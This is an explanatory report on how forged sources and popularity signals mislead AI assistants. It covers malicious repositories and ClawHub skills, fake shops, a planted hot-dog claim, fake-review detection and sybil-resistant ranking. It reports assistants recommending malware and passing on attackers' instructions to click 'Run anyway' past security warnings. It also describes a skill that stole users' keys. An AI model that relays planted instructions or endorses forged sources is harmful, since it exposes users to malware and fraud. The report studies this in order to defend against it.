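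Island's researchers then asked three assistants for tools without giving them any links. They asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart server. Gemini put a malicious repository first, while ChatGPT listed the same one among three options and called it the best place to start. Claude Code, asked for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, recommended a genuine one but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It repeated the attackers' instructions, including to click "Run anyway" if a security warning appeared. In other runs, Claude Code recognised the repository's contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it. Antipov describes a case in which it downloaded a project's files to a test machine, then noticed warning signs and stopped before running them.

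These examples don't show how often the assistants fail. The harm is also hard to measure. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but Antipov points out that this total includes repeated and automated requests and isn't a count of infections. It also doesn't show how many downloads began with an assistant's recommendation.

Stars probably didn't cause the Walmart error, because the repository had only five of them. None of the sellers that He and colleagues listed accepted orders for fewer than 20 stars. A better explanation is that the repository's name and description matched a narrow request that few other projects could meet. Most of the older models that Wan and colleagues tested also favoured text that closely matched the question.

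Listings in other registries may have helped the attackers more than stars did. Island found more than 600 listings of the campaign's repositories on sites such as Glama and LobeHub, some of which reproduced the attackers' instructions in full. Claude Code reached the malicious skill through one such marketplace. Each listing gives a model another copy of the same text under a new source name, and the experiments on repetition suggest that this can make a claim more persuasive. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had added them automatically, with no extra work by the attackers.

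### ClawHavoc

The attack on ClawHub in early 2026 was more concentrated. The security company Koi disclosed it on 1 February, after finding that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. Two weeks later, an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) raised the count to 824 of more than 10,700. Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February in its own report, also titled *ClawHavoc*. Twelve accounts published all of them, and two of the twelve published 90%.

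The attackers named their skills after useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and email connectors, and included 500 to 700 lines of documentation with them. Antiy CERT suspects that a language model wrote much of this text, which it considers the most deceptive part of the attack. A section on prerequisites or set-up told users to install a "helper tool" that was really malware. Documentation of that length used to suggest a careful developer, but it now takes almost no effort to produce.

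It is less clear that forged popularity contributed. Sixty of the malicious skills were still online when Antiy CERT published its report, with 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. O'Reilly's demonstration showed that ClawHub's download counts were easy to inflate, but there is no good evidence that the attackers inflated them. Snyk noted that one of the publishers, zaycv, was a new user with no community history.

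The ClawHavoc campaign is also limited evidence about AI systems, because it shows that forged documentation can fill a registry that agents use, but not that the documentation influenced the agents' choices. Many of the skills relied on a person to copy a command or open a file. Others put the malicious code in their own scripts, where an agent could run it. For example, a fake weather assistant sent the attacker a file containing the user's keys for paid AI services. But download counts don't show whether a person or an agent chose a skill.

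ClawHub responded by automatically hiding any skill that three different users had reported. People can forge these reports too, since someone with three accounts could hide a competitor's honest skill. ClawHub later added malware scanning, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR said in June that its harmless test skill had reached about 26,000 agents with the help of an Instagram advertisement.

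A much larger campaign followed in July. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that it reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole login keys and cloud credentials from developers' computers. The reported thefts are stronger evidence of harm than a download count, but we can't tell from the number of installations which signals persuaded people or agents to install the skills.

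### Fake shops

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested how often assistants send shoppers to risky websites. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand's products and which regional websites it had. The Verge reported the results in November. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives a total of 6,795 answers, which is 15 per brand from each assistant.

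Risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers with a risky website recommended it as a place to shop, only 9% warned against it, and the remaining 34% gave the link without a warning. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its risky answers. If each assistant gave a third of all the answers, the other two together warned users in only about 3% of their risky answers.

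Podqi sells protection against this problem, so it benefits from reporting a high number. It defines risky websites broadly, including shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer might take over later. It also counted answers that mentioned a risky website only to warn against it. About 9% of all answers contained a risky website, and roughly 5% recommended one.

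Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate from a stricter test, which counted only links to malicious websites. In June 2026, Netcraft, which sells protection to brands, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions, mostly about how to log in to large banks and shops. It found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49. When asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's, one assistant recommended a fake shop. In another answer, Copilot's first link was a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

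Forgery probably caused the Kohl's and Wells Fargo errors. Both websites imitated a company's name and appearance, and the assistants presented them as genuine. Podqi's figures are harder to interpret because some errors did not require forgery, such as when assistants invented regional shops for brands that had none. Questions about regional websites and international delivery led to risky websites in 16% of answers, and risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. We would expect this pattern if assistants make most of their mistakes where they have little genuine information.

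Neither test measured the effect of fake reviews or ratings, so we can learn little from them about popularity signals. They do show that a forged source name can work even if the forger doesn't control the real website. Since models favour familiar shops, a scammer can benefit by copying one. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers now use AI to mass-produce convincing copies of real shops. The models that bought obviously fake deals in Manic's experiment would probably struggle to detect these copies too.

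Podqi's test didn't involve real purchases, so it can't show how many people lost money. Android Authority reports that in a separate investigation, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops for Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's shopping results. Scammers had taken advantage of Russell & Bromley no longer trading as an independent retailer. Landymore says such clones are designed to steal shoppers' banking details.

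Google and OpenAI said in response to Podqi's findings that they continue to improve the accuracy of answers and their protection against deceptive websites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate. The share of answers with risky websites fell from 12% in Podqi's first round to 7% in the second, both in September. The fall may be due to changes to the assistants, the removal of some websites, or differences between the rounds.

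### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI assistants would repeat a claim he had made up. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an imaginary contest, the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

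The cause is unusually clear here. The championship didn't exist, so the assistants could only have learned about it from Germain's article or something based on it. The test also did little harm, since people don't make important decisions based on how much a journalist can eat.

The test was easy for the forger, though. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so one page can easily dominate the results. An assistant with a single source can repeat it, say that the evidence is thin, or decline to answer. The result fits the experiment by Metales and colleagues, in which a single false report was often enough to mislead a Gemini model. The result doesn't show that a single page could mislead an assistant into saying that a well-known toaster is dangerous, because many other pages would contradict it.

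Claude's resistance is also ambiguous, because a model can avoid a false claim by rejecting it or by never finding it. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official website with a page of questions and answers, and planted conflicting stories elsewhere. Claude never repeated a false story, but it never used the official website either and kept replying that the brand didn't exist. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and GPT-5, found the official page and cited it in most answers. That is better evidence of resistance, because the model had access to the truth and used it rather than the false stories. Copilot mixed the official and planted material.

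ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) relays the advice that shoppers should distrust a company if all the information about it leads back to one source. This test would have exposed the hot-dog title, but it would be less useful against a forger who publishes reworded versions of the same claim on several websites.

### How much risk does an ordinary user face?

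The tests can't show how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose the questions. Podqi's overall figure depends partly on how many of its questions concerned regional websites and small brands, which people may ask about less often. Island looked for campaign repositories it already knew were malicious. Real users might be safer than these results suggest if they mostly ask about well-known products, or less safe if they let an agent buy or install things without checking.

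It is also unclear whether assistants are worse than ordinary search. None of these tests gave the same questions to people with a search engine, who would meet many of the same fake shops and repositories. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which search engines that use language models filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam. Text written for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers, though twice a very low rate might still be low.

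An assistant can make a fake more convincing by endorsing it. In Podqi's test, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic, whereas a search engine might just list a fake shop among other results. A shopper could mistake Perplexity's answer for independent confirmation, even though it may have been based only on the website's own claims.

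To find out which signal caused an error, researchers would have to change one signal and repeat the question. They could, for example, give a harmless copy of the Walmart repository 500 stars, or keep its five stars and give it a less fitting name. Without such tests, the strongest evidence that forged popularity works outside the laboratory is still the ClawHub counter demonstrations, in which security researchers did the forging.

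## How well can fake reviews be detected?

A shopping assistant would be much harder to mislead if it could recognise fake reviews, or if the shop removed them before the assistant read the page. Researchers have worked on detecting fake reviews since at least 2008, and several report accuracy of 90% or more. Those figures depend heavily on how each study decided which reviews were fake.

### Nobody has the answer key

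Only the writer of a fake review and whoever paid for it know for certain that it is fake. Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, read a large number of Amazon reviews and couldn't reliably pick out the dishonest ones. Fornaciari, Cagnina and Rosso, in *Fake Opinion Detection*, point out that most studies have no real-life reviews with known labels to test against.

As substitutes for confirmed fake reviews, researchers have treated copied reviews as fake, paid people to write fakes, used the verdicts of a website's own filter, and had language models write fakes. Each substitute captures one sort of fake and misses others. The detectors are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort items, so they also learn any flaws in the labels.

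### Copied reviews

Jindal and Liu collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews in June 2006. They counted two reviews as copies if at least 90% of the word pairs found in either appeared in both. They excluded cases where one account had posted twice on the same product, often by clicking the submit button twice. They considered the remaining 55,319 copied reviews almost certainly spam. In 92% of these, the same account had posted the text on different products.

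They then trained a model on reviews of manufactured goods to separate 4,488 copies from about 218,500 other reviews, using the text, the reviewer's other reviews and facts about the product. Given a random copy and a random other review, the model ranked the copy as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the text alone, it did so 63% of the time. Some of the other reviews were presumably fake too, which would lower both scores.

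Jindal and Liu wanted to find fakes that nobody had copied, so they looked at how the model ranked uncopied reviews by likelihood of being spam. Harsh reviews ranked high, especially those from people who had rated several products of one brand well below average. Unusually favourable reviews ranked low, and Jindal and Liu concluded that these were very unlikely to be spam. That conclusion fits badly with later evidence from the Facebook groups, where researchers saw sellers buying five-star reviews. The market may have changed between 2006 and 2019, but the labels probably also contributed to the mismatch, because someone who pastes one text under many products may not behave like a shopper whom a seller recruits to praise a single one.

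### Fakes written to order

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) commissioned reviews they could be certain were fake. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to praise one of 20 Chicago hotels as if they had stayed there. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, matched for length. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake.

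Three students judged 160 of the reviews and were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. Only the first did significantly better than chance. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12% of them fake, although half were.

A classifier that used single words, word pairs and counts of psychologically meaningful words correctly classified 89.8% of reviews of hotels it hadn't seen in training. Using single words alone, the figure was 88.4%. Genuine guests wrote about the room and where things were, with words such as "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location". The paid writers used more superlatives, said "I" more often, and wrote about things outside the hotel itself, such as a husband, a vacation or a business trip.

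These clues exist because the writers had never seen the hotel. A shopper who buys a toaster and gets a refund for a five-star review has the product and can describe it in detail. The 90% figure therefore applies to one kind of fake, written by people who knew little about the hotel and were paid a dollar.

### Yelp's filter

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, filters out reviews it finds suspicious but keeps them publicly visible. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) used Yelp's decisions to label about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, 14% of which Yelp had filtered. They trained and tested their classifiers mostly on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

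A rebuilt version of the word-based classifier of Ott and colleagues reached 88.8% accuracy on the original data, close to the published figure. On Yelp hotel reviews chosen in the same way, the same method reached only 67.6%. When it was trained on the fakes commissioned from paid writers and tested on Yelp's, accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, so what it had learned was almost useless on Yelp.

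Vocabulary explains much of the gap. The commissioned fakes differed from the genuine TripAdvisor reviews in many words, while Yelp's filtered reviews used mostly the same words as Yelp's other reviews and overused only a few, such as "us", "price" and "feel".

Reviewers' behaviour was a much better signal. Mukherjee and colleagues measured five things about each reviewer: the most reviews posted in a day, the share of favourable ratings, the average review length, how far the ratings differed from other people's, and how similar the reviewer's texts were to one another. These measures alone gave 83% accuracy, and adding word pairs raised it to 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants. About 75% of reviewers with a filtered review had posted six or more reviews in a single day, compared with fewer than 10% of other reviewers, a likelihood ratio of at least 7.5.

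The 86% is partly circular because it measures how well a classifier reproduces Yelp's decisions, which Mukherjee and colleagues themselves suspect are based on behaviour. If they are, behaviour would predict the labels well even if the filter were often wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing measures that are fixed by a reviewer's past and that filtering can't change. They also argue that honest people rarely behave this way. The Amazon copies give some support too, since text alone did much worse there than text combined with other information. Behaviour is probably also a better guide to fraud than text, but this study can't show by how much.

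### Who posts fake reviews, and when

The reviews Yelp filters out also show where to expect fraud. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used filtered reviews, about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fakes. A restaurant was more likely to commit review fraud when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to do so, since they gain less from Yelp because diners already know them. Restaurants became more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews when they faced more competition.

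These findings depend on the same filter, and a filter that is more likely to flag extreme reviews will make fake reviews look extreme. But Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation trying to buy reviews, and these data supported the main results.

On Amazon, a seller who wants a verified bad review of a competitor has to buy the competitor's product. A Yelp review needs no purchase, so attacking a rival costs no more than praising oneself. An assistant that suspects only glowing reviews may therefore do reasonably well on Amazon but be misled by fake bad reviews of restaurants on Yelp.

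### Reviews written by language models

People can't tell good machine-written reviews from human ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 288 people in the UK judged 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by ChatGPT o1. They were right 50.8% of the time, about as accurate as guessing. They called 36% of the machine-written reviews fake and 34% of the human ones. The model had been prompted to include typing errors and to invent memories of breakages or late deliveries.

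Seven leading models of early 2025 did no better, with accuracies from 36% to 50%. Most called nearly everything real. On average, they flagged 9% of the machine-written reviews and 17% of the human ones. ChatGPT o1 recognised about 1% of its own reviews. The models tended to trust longer reviews, which a forger can produce for a fraction of a cent. The test used only 25 reviews of each kind, so the exact figures mean little. Newer models may do better, but a shopping assistant without special training is in much the same position.

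Training a classifier helps a lot if its examples come from the same source as the reviews being checked. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Salminen and colleagues assembled about 40,000 Amazon reviews, half of them machine-written, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. It reached 97% accuracy on the remaining 20%, while people reached 55%.

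Kostin and colleagues trained a classifier on hotel and restaurant reviews, including the commissioned fakes from Chicago, then tested it on a sample from Salminen's collection without first training it on matching examples. When the classifier's confidence was low, the system passed the review to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, along with similar reviews from a large labelled database. The full system was right 63% of the time, and the classifier alone 58%. After brief further training on part of Salminen's collection, accuracy rose to 84% for the full system and 83% for the classifier.

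The fake reviews in this November 2026 test came from two older models, GPT-2 (2019) and ULMFiT (2018). Reviews from current models are probably harder to spot.

How well a detector transfers to other kinds of text also depends on the kind it was trained on. *C-ReD* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written Chinese on five kinds of text, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on film reviews scored 1.00 on film reviews, but between 0.74 and 0.95 on essays, news, academic writing and answers to questions. Detectors trained on those other kinds of text did better on film reviews, scoring from 0.91 to almost 1.00. So a detector can work well on reviews without being trained on them, though these tests only used generators whose text the detector had been trained on.

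A forger can choose a generator that the detector wasn't trained on. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that new models appear too quickly for anyone to collect sample reviews from all of them. *Hidden Persuaders* cites work by Kovács and by Wu and colleagues suggesting that detectors may fail when the generator is unknown. A platform could retrain its detector every few months, but the detector would always be somewhat behind the newest models.

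Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest buyer may use a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and a paid reviewer may write by hand. In the *Hidden Persuaders* test, a paid review written by a human would have counted as real.

### Why a good detector still flags honest reviews

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which half the reviews were fake. On real websites, most reviews are honest, so a flagged review is more likely to be honest than it was in the tests. *Hidden Persuaders* cites a 2023 UK government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on large shopping sites is probably fake.

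If 10% of reviews are fake, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of fake reviews and 90% of real ones, as the Chicago hotel classifier did, would still be wrong about half the reviews it flags. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 real ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 10 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 that a review is fake into even odds.

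| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes flagged, per 1,000 reviews | Real reviews flagged, per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged review is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% (UK estimate) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 16% (share that Yelp filtered) | 144 | 84 | 63% |
| 30% (a high estimate for Amazon) | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 50% (a typical test) | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The estimates in the table have the same weakness as everything else in this field, because each depends on somebody's way of labelling fakes.

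Real detectors do worse than the example. Yelp had filtered 14% of the restaurant reviews in the Yelp data. If the error rates from the balanced test stayed the same at that proportion, about 47% of the flags based on behaviour and words would be correct, compared with 23% of the flags based on words alone.

Kostin and colleagues ran a test on 3,000 hotel reviews, a tenth of which were fake. Without further training, their full system caught 45% of the fakes, and only 20% of the reviews it flagged were fake. Further training raised that share to 35%, but the system then caught only a third of the fakes. Its overall accuracy was 86%, lower than the 90% it would have scored by calling every review real. Adding the language model mostly made the system raise fewer false alarms and miss more fakes.

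The harm from false alarms depends on how the flags are used. A platform that bans accounts on these odds would punish many honest customers, but an assistant that only needs a fair average rating can discard some honest reviews with little harm. In the earlier example, 17 fake five-star reviews raised a product's average from 4.3, based on 100 honest reviews, to 4.4. Dropping everything the 90% detector flags would bring the average back to about 4.31. The hotel system without further training would lower it only to about 4.37, leaving most of the increase in place.

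This calculation assumes that a detector's mistakes are unrelated to the rating. *Hidden Persuaders* found that both people and models had more trouble recognising human reviews as genuine when the rating was high. A detector with this bias would discard genuine positive reviews and make good products' ratings too low.

### What a model can check from the product page

An assistant reading a product page usually sees the text of some reviews, their dates and ratings, perhaps the reviewers' names, and sometimes a label for verified purchases. The platform has much more data. Mukherjee and colleagues list network addresses, locations, session logs, mouse movements, clicks and links between users as data Yelp might use internally. A shop also has its order and payment records. Much of this could connect accounts that look unrelated on the page.

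The assistant also reads reviews that the platform has already filtered. Suppose a platform's own detector is right 90% of the time and removes everything it flags from the 1,000 reviews above. That leaves 810 real reviews and 10 fakes. If the assistant then ran an equally accurate detector that made independent mistakes, it would flag 9 fakes and 81 real reviews, so only one in ten flagged reviews would be fake. The remaining fakes will also tend to be more convincing. Platforms can take weeks to delete a fake, though, so recent reviews have been checked less than old ones.

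Reading for suspicious wording is the easiest check for a language model and probably the least useful. A model is about as likely to suspect a genuine review as a well-made machine-written fake, or even more likely. Concrete detail used to suggest an honest writer, but a model can invent a specific flaw, such as a loose handle, as easily as general praise. The check may still catch careless fakes, such as a review that describes a different product.

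Comparing the reviews with one another is more reliable when it finds copies, because nearly identical paragraphs from two accounts are hard to explain innocently. But Jindal and Liu found only 3,067 such reviews among 5.8 million, about one in 1,900. Nearly all the copying was across products, which a single page doesn't show, and rewording a review defeats the check. Finding no copies is therefore almost no evidence that the reviews are honest.

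Review dates can reveal a campaign to recruit fake reviewers. The campaigns on Amazon were short, so a sudden burst of five-star reviews deserves some suspicion, although a price cut or an advertisement can also produce a burst of genuine ones. To spot a burst, the assistant needs the dates of all the reviews, but many pages show only a selection.

The assistant may learn more from the ratings that follow a burst of reviews, since ratings for the products with recruited reviews fell after the campaigns ended. Comparing the newest ratings with older ones is useful even if no review is fake, because the product may have gotten worse.

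Verified reviews cost far more to forge, so a verified label makes large numbers of fakes less likely, but it doesn't show that the buyer was honest.

The circumstances that Luca and Zervas identified are also easy to check. An assistant can see that a restaurant is independent, has nine reviews, and got two bad ones last month, just before three glowing ones. These facts don't show that a particular review is fake, but they raise the odds that it is before any other check. The base-rate table shows how much those higher odds affect the chance that a flagged review is fake.

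An agent that can open reviewers' public profiles could calculate most of the five behavioural measures itself, since they need only dates, ratings and text. This is the most promising check available from outside the platform, though opening 100 profiles for one small purchase takes time and money. It also fails for reviewers with no other reviews. In Jindal and Liu's data, 68% of reviewers had written only one review, and a forger with a supply of new accounts can make every fake reviewer look like one of them.

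An assistant can't run any of these checks if it receives only an average rating and a review count, as it might from a product feed.

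## What can defences against fake accounts guarantee?

An assistant that receives only a rating and a count depends on their publisher to keep out fake accounts. A detector that caught past fakes may miss new ones, because forgers can change their methods. It would be better to have a proof that a forger with given resources can add no more than a certain number of votes. Computer scientists have found several such proofs, but each relies on an assumption about the forger or the users, and these assumptions usually don't hold for star and download counts.

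### One party, many accounts

A sybil is one of many fake accounts that a single party controls. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that, except under unrealistic conditions, an open system can't prevent sybils without a trusted authority that ties each identity to one party.

Without an authority, the system must either test newcomers itself or rely on members to vouch for them. Two newcomers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one alone couldn't, such as each solving a hard puzzle in the same minute. If the puzzle keeps a cheap laptop busy for the full minute, a forger with 500 times the computing power can open 500 accounts in that time. If people can join at different times, one cheap laptop can open 1,440 accounts a day. The test therefore works only if everyone has about the same resources and the system tests everyone at once.

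Vouching has similar problems. If five vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, a forger with five accounts can admit any number of others. Even a forger who can pass only one test at a time benefits if members test newcomers at different times. If there are 10,000 honest members and each newcomer needs 20 vouchers, the forger can get 500 accounts accepted by using a new name with each group of 20.

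GitHub is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a good defence there. But GitHub gives out accounts without checking that each belongs to a different person. If a project has 900 stars, at most 900 people starred it, and possibly only one did. The same goes for followers, upvotes, reviews that need no purchase, and the three user reports that were enough to hide a skill on ClawHub. Downloads are worse because most registries don't tie them to accounts at all. Those registries would have to do so before they could use most of the defences below.

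According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate sybils completely, and about half the papers it reviewed either proposed certification or offered no solution. The survey notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate.

### Counting friendships

Creating a million fake accounts is easier than getting a million real people to trust them, and several defences rely on this difference. They treat accounts as points in a network, joined by links that represent real relationships. A link between an honest account and a fake one (a sybil) is called an attack edge. Sybils can link to one another freely, but if there are few attack edges, the sybils as a group are only weakly connected to the honest accounts.

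Random walks can find the attack edges that link honest accounts to the sybil region. A walk starts at a random honest account and follows a randomly chosen link at each step. In a network of *n* honest accounts with *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps has at most a *g* × *l* ÷ *n* chance of entering the sybil region. With a million honest accounts and 100 attack edges, that limit is 0.2% for a walk of 20 steps and 20% for one of 2,000.

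In SybilGuard, a design from 2006, each account has a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link, so two walks that enter an account by the same link stay together from then on. An honest account accepts a newcomer only if their walks cross and the newcomer has registered at the crossing point, where each walk has room for one registration. All walks that leave the sybil region through one attack edge follow the same path and differ only in how far they get. The forger therefore can't register more sybils per attack edge than there are steps in a walk. Honest walks need on the order of √*n* × log *n* steps to cross reliably.

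SybilLimit replaces the long walk with many short ones of about log *n* steps. It compares only the last link of each walk, and caps how many newcomers can be accepted through any one of those links. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues proved in *SybilLimit* that this reduces accepted sybils to the order of log *n* per attack edge. For a million users, log *n* is about 20 (in base 2), so 100 attack edges would let in about 2,000 sybils, leaving aside constant factors. In their simulation of a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 10 sybils per attack edge, or 1,000 for 100 edges, while SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 per edge, or about 200,000.

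Both guarantees are probabilistic and cover nearly all honest accounts. In the simulated network, SybilGuard's guarantee fails above about 15,000 attack edges, while SybilLimit's holds up to about 100,000. Yu and colleagues proved that no scheme of this type can do much better, since any such scheme will accept at least a constant number of sybils per attack edge.

Even a nearly optimal bound on the number of accepted sybils does little to protect a new skill's star count. A thousand sybils among a million honest users can't swing a vote in which everyone takes part, but most packages and skills get very few votes, and a forger can use all the accepted sybils on a single one. If a defence accepts 10 sybils per attack edge, four attack edges would give the forger 40 accounts, more than the 31 that could put any song in the lead early in the song experiment.

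### When honest users don't know each other

The proofs also assume that the honest network is fast mixing, which means that after a few steps, a random walk's position depends very little on where it started. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science authors. However, *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) cites later measurements suggesting that many real networks mix more slowly.

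Viswanath and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes, and found that all four ranked accounts by how well they were connected to a chosen trusted account. This picked out the tightly knit community around that account. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities performed about as well as the specialised schemes.

This is a problem when honest users form several communities. In one test, 512 honest accounts were split into two halves with only five links between them, and 256 sybils had 40 links to random honest accounts. About 20 of those links would have gone to the trusted account's half, giving it more links to the sybils than to the other honest half. All the schemes did little better than chance at ranking sybils below honest accounts. Across eight real networks, accuracy was lower where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81).

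The forger can also choose whom to befriend. When Viswanath and colleagues let sybils link to people close to the trusted account in a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the schemes ranked sybils above honest users. Some of the paper's tests used fewer sybils than the maximum that SybilGuard and SybilLimit may accept under their own bounds, so poor results there don't contradict the proofs, but they show that the proven guarantees can be of little use.

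Viswanath and colleagues suggested giving the schemes known honest accounts in each community. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues presented in 2012, spreads trust from such accounts through short random walks and gives staff a ranked list to inspect. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most suspicious were fake, judging by samples. Only about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because of user reports were fake. So the approach can direct human attention very well, at least on a network where people mostly befriend those they know.

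This defence suits GitHub less well. Anyone there can follow an account or star a project without the other side's consent, so those links are weak evidence of trust. Links that require some effort from an honest developer, such as accepting someone's code into a project, would be better. A skill registry that records only authors and downloads has no such links.

### Why no formula can fix a global count

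In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that any symmetric scoring formula lets some account improve its rank by creating sybils (fake accounts), unless the formula gives everyone the same score, which makes it useless. As Traupman explains the term, symmetric scores don't change when the accounts are relabelled, so they depend only on the pattern of links. A registry therefore can't fully protect its star count with a symmetric formula, such as one that gives more weight to stars from accounts that have many stars themselves. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, in which the result holds even if the forger can add only one sybil.

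A small network shows the idea. Ana and Ben both endorse Carla, and nobody endorses Dan:

Ana → Carla ← Ben  Dan

Dan creates three sybils and copies the pattern:

Ana 2 → Carla 2 ← Ben 2

The two groups differ only in their names, so a symmetric formula must give Carla 2 the same score as Carla. Dan started at the bottom and now owns an account that ties for first place. If Dan's original account also endorses Carla 2, a plain count of endorsements puts Carla 2 ahead by three to two.

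Now suppose the system measures trust outwards from Ana. Carla gets some, because Ana endorses her. Carla 2 gets none, because no path leads from Ana to any of Dan's accounts, however many he has. But Ben gets none either, even though he is honest, because nobody Ana trusts has endorsed him.

Some measures with a starting point resist sybils fully, and others only partly. Max-flow scores an account by how much trust can flow to it through endorsements. Loiseau notes that sybils can't increase a forger's score under max-flow, but the forger can still gain in rank. Suppose Ana, the starting point, gives Dan 2 units of trust and Ben 1, and Dan passes up to 2 on to Ben. Ben's score is 3 and Dan's is 2. If Dan withdraws the endorsement, Ben falls to 1 and Dan moves ahead. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as safe for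 ranks too, but that holds only if forgers can't withdraw their endorsements. PathRank ranks accounts by the length of the shortest path from the starting point. It avoids the problem because withdrawing an endorsement can only lower accounts that are already further away than Dan.

Stannat and colleagues point out another weakness that matters more for star counts. Under max-flow, a hundred sybils behind Dan can each have the same score as Dan. None of them outranks Dan, but a registry that adds up the scores of everyone who starred a package would count Dan's trust a hundred times. The voting scheme SumUp, one of the four that Viswanath and colleagues tested, deals with this by limiting how many votes can arrive through each link. Its accuracy varied widely between networks because sybils sometimes got into the inner region where SumUp counts every vote.

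Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016), in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, worked out a forger's best strategy under five measures. Under a simple average of ratings, the forger should create as many fake accounts (sybils) as possible and have each give a top rating. Under PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by random walks, the forger should again create as many sybils as possible, but the forger and the sybils should all endorse one another. If every walk starts from a chosen account, only one sybil is useful. Only the fifth measure, personalised hitting time, makes sybils useless. It scores an account by the chance that a walk from the chosen account reaches it at least once before ending.

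Suppose Ana endorses Ben and Dan equally, both endorse Ana, and a walk from Ana has an 80% chance of continuing at each step. Ben and Dan each get 22% of the walk's visits. If Dan stops endorsing Ana and swaps endorsements with one sybil, walks that reach Dan go back and forth between the two accounts until they end. Dan's share rises to 33%, and Ben's falls to 12%. Under personalised hitting time, Dan's score stays at 59%, because repeat visits don't count. Ben's score falls from 59% to 40%, because walks no longer return from Dan to Ana, but Dan could cause that without a sybil, just by dropping the endorsement of Ana. Liu and colleagues found the gain from dropping endorsements negligible in larger networks. They also assume that no honest account endorses a sybil, so a defence still has to keep the forger from making attack edges.

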